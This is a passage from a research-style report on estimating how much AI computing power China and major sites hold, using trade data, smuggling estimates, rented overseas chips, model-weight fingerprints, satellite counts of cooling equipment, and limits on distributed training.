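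The main weakness of trade records is their product codes. The codes for processors and computers cover everything from laptop parts to AI servers, and World Trade Atlas, a website that maps trade data, warns that they can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. An analyst has to guess which shipments contain AI chips, for instance from the exporting country or the value per kilogram. The records also depend on traders declaring their goods truthfully. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. According to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), a syndicate had declared them as electric components and was about to send them to another Asian country.

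Analysts can catch some false declarations by comparing mirror statistics, the two countries' records of the same trade. Malaysia's recorded exports to China, for example, should roughly match China's recorded imports from Malaysia. But *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce this pattern, because the exporter has to hide the servers from Malaysian officials. Epoch AI notes that selling such chips isn't illegal inside China, so the importer has less reason to lie.

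Other things can also open a gap between mirror statistics:

- China usually records where goods were made, and Malaysia records where it thinks they are going. A server that a Malaysian factory built and a Hong Kong trader resold may count as an import from Malaysia in one set of records and an export to Hong Kong in the other.
- Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export figures.
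- The two customs services may use different codes for the same machine.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January. These differences are normally far too small to explain a sixfold gap.

Not every server contains restricted chips. A gap would point to smuggling if it opened when the export rules tightened, and to differences in record-keeping if it had existed for years.

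Epoch AI's figures for two large smuggling cases imply that, at the manufacturer's price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy servers holding 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. Smugglers charge one and a half to two times that price, so if the Chinese importers declared what they paid, the figure would be 90,000 to 140,000. Adding these chips to other estimates of smuggling could count the same servers twice.

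Mirror statistics also miss chips whose exporters and importers lie in the same way, and they don't follow a chip after it arrives. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte says it had the export permits when it shipped the rack in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Taiwan's records would therefore correctly show the chips going to Malaysia.

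### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one of chips that left legal supply chains and one of chips on sale in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations. These cover about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China, though the prosecutors explicitly allege arrival in China for only $510 million worth. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's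 data centres.

Epoch AI then discounted the allegations, since courts haven't yet tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Megaspeed, it allowed for the possibility that none did. It also scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that investigators have found 25% of the smuggling, close to estimated detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the spread comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI lets vary between 10% and 80%.

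The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per dealer are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with higher figures for the months of 2025 when the US stopped H20 sales and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. Epoch AI guessed that 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers and the rest go straight to users. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

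The blended interval is narrower than either original because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two. Averaging makes sense if the two estimates have unrelated errors, but both rely on some of the same chips and news stories. An analyst who wants an upper bound should therefore prefer the dealer method's 2.3 million to the blended 1.6 million.

Two earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, and Zakaria built on that figure to reach his 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Much of the difference comes from the type of chip rather than the number, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count as roughly 2.5 H100e each. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public, so one indictment can change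 these estimates by almost a third. All three estimates share a method and some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Using Epoch AI's median instead of Zakaria's raises the estimated stock inside China from 1.8 to about 2.0 million H100e.

Press reports have also credited Epoch AI with an estimate of "two million chips". That number doesn't appear in the April study or in Epoch AI's summary of it, which still gave 660,000 H100e in late November 2026. Epoch AI's median chip count is 466,000, and the top of its interval is 1.1 million.

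SemiAnalysis's figure of over 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia hardware has to be converted to H100 equivalents (H100e) to compare it with Epoch AI's estimate. At the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI's data centres, 1.5 GW would power 1.0 million H100e of Hopper chips or 1.8 million H100e of Blackwell chips. If the 1.5 GW includes cooling, the range falls to 0.7 to 1.3 million at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4. These estimates are all above Epoch AI's median but mostly within its interval. The comparison assumes that SemiAnalysis also counts only chips physically in China, because Epoch AI excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

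Official documents alone would reveal very little of this. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that searches public records, traced chips into China through research institutions, other Asian countries and shell companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS found 56 chips worth $1.7 million that universities and institutes had bought in about six months, and $13.4 million of GPUs that had travelled through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025. The group counts only chips named explicitly in the records and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

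### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest item in Zakaria's count and, in his words, "the mother of all uncertainties". He added up the likely size of clusters that Chinese companies use abroad, most of them in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for clusters nobody has found. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him.

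In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model to estimate that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of its computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. It treats that size as the minimum for training the most advanced models. The rented chips in these clusters amount to about 1.2 million H100e. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants.

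These figures don't fit easily with the April count. Johor and a smaller site in Indonesia added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. If the whole rented pool is now 1.2 million, it was only about 0.5 million at the start of the year, half of Zakaria's central estimate and below the bottom of his range. If 1.2 million is also a fifth of China's total, that total is about 6 million, more than twice the April figure. The number of chips inside China would have had to grow from 1.8 million to nearly 5 million within a year, but Huawei made perhaps 600,000 H100e in that time and most of the approved H200s didn't ship. ChinaTalk calls the new numbers "illustrative, not gospel", and the 6 million total is probably too high.

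Zakaria doubted in April that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader replied that the distance between China and a foreign data centre hardly matters for training. The chips used for a run are together in Johor, and the engineers in China only need to send instructions and files. ChinaTalk's later article implicitly supports the reader's view, since it treats the rented clusters as among the best that Chinese developers have.

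Whether to count rented chips depends on the question. They belong in an estimate of how large a run a Chinese developer could do this month, but not in an estimate of what China could do if the United States cut it off, since the owners or their governments can end the rental. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026, and a US rule that took effect the same month requires a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. The rule doesn't yet cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, could be counted toward three countries if an American company owns it and a Chinese company uses it, so analysts who add up national totals have to use one definition throughout.

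### What model weights show about the chips

A trained model's parameters, or weights, can provide a new kind of evidence about which chips its developer used. Before training, the developer fills the weights with random numbers, which a program generates from a starting number called a seed. The GPU splits this work among its processor cores, so the same seed puts the numbers in a different order on chips with different numbers of cores. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training leaves a few of the initial values almost unchanged, and an analyst who finds them can search for the combination of seed and chip that reproduces them.

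Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this method to models that Chinese companies have published. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026, match Blackwell chips. Older models from the same companies match Hoppers, as do the newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent and three other developers. With about 6 trillion combinations to try, he calculates that the best match by luck would be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The strongest matches for the six models are 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

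DePue also tested the result for one DeepSeek model on real chips. A B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected, 445 of them exactly, and an H100 couldn't reproduce them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his findings, but he doesn't name them. As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

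The fingerprint shows which chip generated the initial numbers. A developer could generate them on one chip and train on another, though it would have little reason to. The method doesn't show whether the chips were in Shanghai or Johor, so it can't be used to distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones, which is the distinction that matters most for the estimates.

It also adds little to the count. DePue estimates from the size of each model and the amount of training data that the runs needed between 500 and 3,000 Blackwells each. (The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for an earlier DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.) His best estimates for the five runs he lists total 6,600 to 9,250 chips, or about 17,000 to 23,000 H100e. That is about 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips and 2% of ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips, so either smuggling or renting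 alone could have supplied all five runs.

### Two checks on the total

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, estimates the country's chip count from the work its chips do. Corvino estimates that answering users, ranking videos, running surveillance systems and other inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He assumes inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference. He adds 128,000 for training, which makes a minimum of about 558,000. He then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since the rest are in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e. The estimate would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

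Corvino and Zakaria worked separately and compared their results only at the end. Their totals are close, whether Zakaria's is 2.7 million chips, as Corvino reports, or 2.8 million, the sum of the four sources in Zakaria's article. But Corvino's last step makes the match less impressive. He divides 558,000 chips by 20%. That number already includes idle inference chips, and the training figure already allows for clusters that work only four months a year. If 20% is the share of all chips that are working at a given moment, he should divide only the number of working chips by it. There are 237,000 working inference chips and about 34,000 working training chips, averaged over the year, which gives a total of 1.4 million.

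Corvino's 20% also refers to chips that China has bought, so his total should be compared with the 1.8 million H100e inside the country, excluding the million rented abroad. His corrected estimate ranges from 0.9 million at 30% to 2.7 million at 10%, so it is consistent with 1.8 million but also with half that. The supply-side count remains the better estimate, and the demand-side one mostly shows that it isn't wildly wrong.

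An official Chinese figure offers another check on Zakaria's estimate that China has the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s inside its borders. A reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed to a speech on a government website that put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s (1.59e21 FLOP/s) by the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if they count 8-bit operations.

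Adding up known data centres gives a less reliable estimate for China than for the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared countries using Epoch AI's data on large clusters, and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The staff also left China out of their chart of planned clusters through 2030 because they had too little information about its plans.

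## How much computing can a site's power supply support?

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a data centre has to remove that heat or the chips will fail. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that the cooling equipment is hard to hide because it is big and sits outdoors. An analyst can count the cooling units on a satellite image, estimate how much power the chips inside can draw, and divide by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips. This method also covers smuggled chips, which sales and customs records can miss, because they give off as much heat as legal ones.

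### What a satellite image shows

The analyst first has to find the site. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. When it has only a rough location, its staff search the area on Google Earth and on free, low-resolution images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. For instance, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the staff found a large patch of freshly cleared land in Madison County and recognised the buildings on it from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's data centres in New Albany, Ohio.

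From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. The clearest difference is the cooling equipment, which usually appears as rows of rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. Most data centres also have a row of backup diesel generators along one side and a substation nearby, where power arrives from the grid. American substations usually look like a grey slab covered in electrical equipment, while Chinese ones are often inside a building with cables coming out of it.

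At a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel or better, an analyst can count the fans on each cooling unit, which helps to identify the unit's type and size. Cooling equipment can also show which buildings hold AI chips. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones, and only two have enough cooling for AI.

Satellite images can also show whether the equipment is running. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the opening of one building to May 2026 from these smears and the cars parked in front. In March the building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was rising from the towers, so Epoch AI didn't count it.

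### What permits and company documents add

A data centre's diesel generators pollute the air when they run, so American operators normally need an air quality permit for them. The permit documents give at least the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Operators often install enough backup to cover the site's peak demand, and in those cases the generators' total capacity is a fair estimate of the whole facility's power. But some sites have much less backup, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centres. Estimates based on generator permits alone would therefore be too low for the sites that matter most.

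Permits are also one of the best sources on what a company plans to build, though plans change. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gave a completion date in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI also expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026, but later estimated that the site had only about 0.7 GW in April and passed 1 GW by mid-June. A bound for next year that counts planned capacity will often be too high, which is safer for an upper bound than being too low.

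### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI fitted its cooling model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For each type of unit, the model predicts how much heat it can remove from features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit. Two formulas then convert the cooling capacity into electrical power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

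total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment removes heat from lights and power supplies as well as servers. The total cooling capacity therefore lies between the IT power and the power of the whole facility.

Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. This assumption affects the chip estimate when a permit or press release gives only a site's total power. A site with 100 MW of total power has 83 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2 and 71 MW at 1.4, so the estimated chip count is 17% higher if the owner is Google. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09, though its peak would be higher.

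A third formula converts IT power into a number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum listed on the chip's data sheet. The server overhead covers the power used by processors, memory and network cards in the same server, and the IT overhead of 1.14 covers equipment outside the servers. For Nvidia's GB200, which draws 1,200 watts, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, which gives the 2,090 watts per chip used in the OpenAI calculation. Epoch AI also uses 1.74 for chips whose makers publish too little about their servers.

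The analyst still has to know which chips are inside, which satellite images can't show. Epoch AI infers the type from who owns the site and when it opened, using its estimates of what each company bought and assuming that chips start running one quarter after their sale. It assumes, for example, that a Google site that opened in early 2026 holds a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7. A wrong guess can change the estimate by a factor of 1.76, because a megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 1,210 if they are GB200s.

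### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a good test of the method because its owner has published numbers for it. In an image from 8 September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers, which could support about 200 MW, or about 96,000 GB200s at 2,090 watts per chip.

SpaceX later disclosed the actual figures in its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". The estimate from the chillers is therefore 13% too low, which is good accuracy for a method based on counting fans. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers, so it adds the 14% for other equipment and gets 239 MW of IT power.

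The S-1 also lists a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 MW. Epoch AI concludes from satellite images that the expansion was running by mid-June 2026. The site's IT power was then

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW.

Epoch AI counts both types of chip as about 2.53 H100e, so the site's computing power was

440,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.11 million H100e.

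Epoch AI's published figures are 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e, and its ranking still gave 946 MW in early November.

An analyst who knew only the 946 MW could divide it by 2,090 watts per chip to get 453,000 chips, or 1.14 million H100e, 3% more than Epoch AI's figure. This shows that the assumed power per chip is about right, but it can't confirm the 946 MW, because that number also comes from SpaceX. Two Epoch AI estimates can help confirm it: the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the gas turbines could supply about 900 MW. An analyst without the S-1 who used only the cooling estimate would get about 1.03 million H100e, 8% less than Epoch AI's figure.

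The S-1 qualifies its figures with "at least" and "over", so 946 MW is closer to a minimum than to a maximum. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the two sites by a firm that tracks power and data-centre projects, gives roughly 550,000 GPUs for Colossus 2, a quarter more than Epoch AI's 440,000. A later version of Epoch AI's database raises its figures for the site to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, which would be about 580,000 chips if they are all Blackwells. Part of this capacity serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

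### Horinger and the value of a megawatt

At Horinger, Huawei has disclosed much less and uses less efficient chips. By August 2026 three of the site's buildings were running AI chips, with 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 81,000 H100e. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article about Epoch AI's study of the site, attributes this figure to about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs. A 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed and a 910B about a third, so these chips total 82,000 to 83,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

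Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. (With the later figure for Colossus 2, it is 5.5%.) But Horinger has 170 MW of IT power, which is 18% of Colossus 2's 946 MW. The difference comes from the chips. Horinger supports 81,000 H100e, or about 480 per megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets about 1,180 per megawatt. If Huawei could fill the same buildings with Blackwells, they would hold about 200,000 H100e. That is 2.5 times as many, which matches a SemiAnalysis figure, cited by Xataka, for how much more efficient Nvidia's newest chips are.

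| Site | Main chips | IT power, MW | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 1 | H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | GB200, GB300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Blackwell | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, including those for the older site in its *Colossus 1* (2026). Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, has a quarter more electrical power but a fifth less computing power than Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI. The site with the most megawatts therefore may not have the most computing power.

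Computing power per megawatt also rises as chips improve. According to Epoch AI, the electrical power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since 2024, and its computing power every seven. Over a year, electrical power grows by a factor of 2.3 and computing power by a factor of 3.3, so the largest site gets about 40% more computing from each megawatt. A two-year-old figure for H100e per megawatt would therefore understate a new site's computing power by about half.

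Huawei's next chips may not follow this pattern. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to open in early 2028 with the Ascend 950. It would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt, fewer than the chips there now provide. Like Nvidia's H20, the Ascend 950 may be better at inference than its H100e suggests, but for a bound on training it would lower Horinger's computing per megawatt.

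Epoch AI also assumes that some racks are empty, so it multiplies the capacity of the buildings at Horinger by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. Xataka reports a capacity of 286 MW for four buildings, one of which isn't open yet. Since 76% of 286 is 217, and Epoch AI expects 216 MW of IT power when the fourth building opens, the 286 MW is probably what the buildings could draw with every rack full. The site's substation can supply 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW, which are in the same range. An upper bound should assume that every rack is full, which would raise the three open buildings from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e.

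Xataka concludes that chips, not electricity, limit China's data centres. Power capacity therefore gives a much looser bound on computing in China than in the United States. Huawei can build more halls than it can fill with chips, so its sales are a better guide to how many chips it has than its buildings are.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI tested the cooling model on Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute for the same towers. An industry rule of thumb is that every 3 gallons per minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow would give a capacity of 211.7 MW.

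The model did almost as well in the other case where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity. These tests, and the range of 77% to 118% for sites with only an indirect reference value, overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit the same reference data. Its largest error was higher before the adjustment. Even larger errors are possible, because the makers' specifications show that the same cooling unit can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

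Epoch AI's power estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, which gives an 80% range of about 120 to 240 MW for a site it puts at 170 MW. Estimates in H100e have larger errors because they also depend on the type of chip, except at sites like Colossus 2 where the owner has disclosed the chips.

Using several sources for one site can reduce the error. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of total power, some from direct reports of the site's capacity and some from its own cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4 and GB200 chips, 147 MW would power about 50,000 chips per building, and 190 MW about 65,000. A central estimate should use 50,000, but an upper bound should use 65,000 unless the analyst can explain why the highest power estimate is wrong.

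Epoch AI wrongly put Fairwater in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. An evaporative tower removes much more heat than a dry unit with fans of the same size, because some of its water evaporates and carries heat away, while the dry unit only blows air over pipes. At a smaller site, the same mistake might have produced a believable number that nobody questioned.

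The model doesn't work for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. One of these can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become rarer as chips use more power in less space, but for now an analyst needs another source of information about these buildings.

### Why the result isn't a ceiling

Dividing a site's IT power by the power per chip gives the number of chips that could all run at full power at once. An operator can install more than that. Chips need a higher voltage to run faster, so the last part of their speed uses a disproportionate share of their power, and an operator can limit each chip to less than its maximum. Suppose that servers held to 75% of their full power still do 90% of the arithmetic. A site built for 100,000 chips could then run 133,000, and together they would do 20% more work.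 (These percentages are only an illustration, and the real ones depend on the chip and the job.)

The actor may also have better chips than the analyst assumed. If Horinger used Blackwells, it would have 200,000 H100e instead of 81,000, but it would look the same on a satellite image because the buildings would give off the same amount of heat. For a strict bound, the analyst should assume the most efficient chip the actor could have bought or smuggled in that quantity.

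The number of cooling units isn't a hard limit either. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in early 2027 but expects its permanent cooling to support only about 1.39 GW. Mobile coolers could cover the rest.

Colossus 2 has grown without a grid connection, so the connection isn't always a firm limit on a site's computing. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was studying whether it could supply the site with between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, and xAI hadn't yet made a final request. Cleanview reports that a year later the site still had no utility power and got all its electricity from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines on satellite images from mid-May 2026, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that supports about 930 MW of IT power, close to Epoch AI's 946 MW.

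Permits were a poor guide to these turbines. In March 2026 Mississippi's environmental regulator approved 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1.2 GW, but two months later the company hadn't installed any of them. The turbines on the site were all mobile units on trailers, which the regulator exempts from permits for up to a year. Their combined capacity was close to the permitted total. At Colossus 1, the permit covered 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 on the site at the peak.

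Even people with a strong reason to count the turbines found it hard. The groups that sued the company in April 2026 believed there were 33 in Southaven, but the regulator then confirmed 46. A few weeks later, Cleanview put the number at 59. It is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to miscounting, because the company added 19 turbines between March and May.

Turbine suppliers' accounts are another source. SemiAnalysis looked at Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out gas turbines. Musk's firm made up 67% of Solaris's order book, or 1,140 MW, and Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for it by the second quarter of 2027. Southaven alone had more than that a year earlier because Musk's firm also got turbines elsewhere, so one supplier's order book gives only a minimum for the site's power.

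The power supply of Colossus 2 can still be used to calculate a ceiling on its computing power. With the 1.3 GW of turbines it had in May 2026, a PUE as low as Google's 1.09, and only GB200s installed, the site would have about 1,190 MW of IT power and 1.44 million H100e of computing power, 30% more than Epoch AI's figure for June. The later figure of 1,475,000 H100e is above this ceiling. At a PUE of 1.09, its 1,246 MW of IT power would need about 1,360 MW in total, so if both estimates are right, the company has added generators or a grid connection since May. A ceiling based on power applies only to the date of the image, and it may be out of date within months at a site where the owner can bring in generators on trailers.

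### Connection requests and electricity use

Public records of requests to connect to the grid are a poor guide to how much power the industry will have, because a request costs far less than a data centre and a developer may apply in several places but build in only one. Texas had about 474 GW of requests from large users, while the 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database, spread over several countries, can draw 20.4 GW in total, including cooling. Most of the Texas requests can't become AI data centres within a few years, because nobody could make enough chips to fill them. Epoch AI counts a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion.

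The total of all power requests overstates what the industry will build, but a single site can use more power than its owner requested, because the request leaves out power that the owner generates itself. The owner of Colossus 2 was already building it without having made a final request.

Electricity use has the opposite problem. Epoch AI says that AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because chips sit idle between jobs and equipment needs maintenance. A site that uses 100 MW on average can therefore probably draw 125 to 167 MW. Dividing the 100 MW by the power per chip would miss between a fifth and two-fifths of the chips. A bound has to include them because the owner could use them for a training run.

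The low average also gives operators a reason to install more chips than the site can run at full power. If the chips rarely all draw their maximum at once, an operator can add more and limit their power during the few hours when they do.

### How much the site databases cover

When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%. In early December, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Because the world's stock of chips is growing quickly, Epoch AI has to keep adding sites to cover the same share.

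The interval is wide because the share depends on two uncertain estimates, the computing power at the sites Epoch AI tracks and the total in use worldwide. Epoch AI takes the worldwide total from its chip sales database, so errors in that database also affect the share.

Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. It generally includes a US site only if its IT power will reach about 100 MW when complete, and it uses a lower threshold elsewhere. The database's total for the world, a country or a company is therefore a minimum. At 2,090 watts per chip, 100 MW is enough for about 48,000 GB200s, or 121,000 H100e. A site just below the US threshold could hold 50% more than the three AI buildings open at Horinger combined.

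## How much of the hardware can work on one run?

A company with a million chips at ten sites may not be able to use them all efficiently on one training run. The chips exchange data constantly during a run, and if the links between them are slow, they spend most of their time waiting. The formula for a capacity bound has no separate term for this waiting, which lowers utilisation. An analyst who adds up all of a company's chips and assumes 30% utilisation has therefore also assumed that the links are fast enough to allow that. This is usually true within one building, but between sites it depends on how much data the run has to send and how often.

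### What travels over which link

The interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, gets slower with distance. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU can send 7,200 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) to the others. For traffic to other racks, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* counts 72 network ports of 400 Gbit/s, or one per GPU, which is an eighteenth of the speed within the rack. Data travels between sites through long-distance optical fibre. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits per second (Tbit/s), about as much as the network ports of seven such racks.

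A large model doesn't fit on one chip. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, and an Nvidia B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so developers need 11 chips just to store the parameters and several times as many to train them. They split the work in four main ways:

- Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of each layer among several chips. The chips have to swap activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, at every layer, so developers keep this traffic inside a rack where they can.
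- Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so activations have to travel to the right chips and back at every such layer.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different groups of chips. Activations cross only from one group to the next, which the network of a building can handle.
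- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. After each batch of text the groups add up their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the parameters, so that all copies stay the same.

Data parallelism needs only one exchange per batch, which makes it the natural way to split a run between sites.

### One exchange of gradients

Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a model with a trillion parameters. After each batch, each site sends one 16-bit number per parameter to the other, or 1e12 × 16 = 1.6e13 bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the speed of the link.

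| Link | Speed | Time for 1.6e13 bits |
|---|---|---|
| MAREA cable, full capacity | 200 Tbit/s | 0.08 seconds |
| Dedicated fibre | 100 Tbit/s | 0.16 seconds |
| Business internet connection | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| Slower internet connection | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours |
| Typical home upload | 60 Mbit/s | 3.1 days |

Whether 0.16 seconds is short depends on how long a batch takes. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 updates, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In a 100-day run, that is one update every 37 seconds. Epoch AI allows exchanges to add at most 5% to the length of the run. Each exchange can then take 1.8 seconds, which requires a link that carries about 9 Tbit/s. At 1 Gbit/s, the exchanges alone would take 119 years.

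Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, extra text in a batch hardly improves the update and so wastes computation.

### Exchanging updates less often

Sites don't have to exchange gradients after every batch. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which works in rounds:

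1. Every site starts from the same parameters and trains alone, on its own text, for a fixed number of batches.
2. Each site calculates the difference between its old and new parameters, which is the combined effect of all its updates in the round.
3. The sites average these differences and apply the average to the old parameters. They also carry over part of the previous round's change, a technique called momentum.
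4. Every site copies the result and starts the next round.

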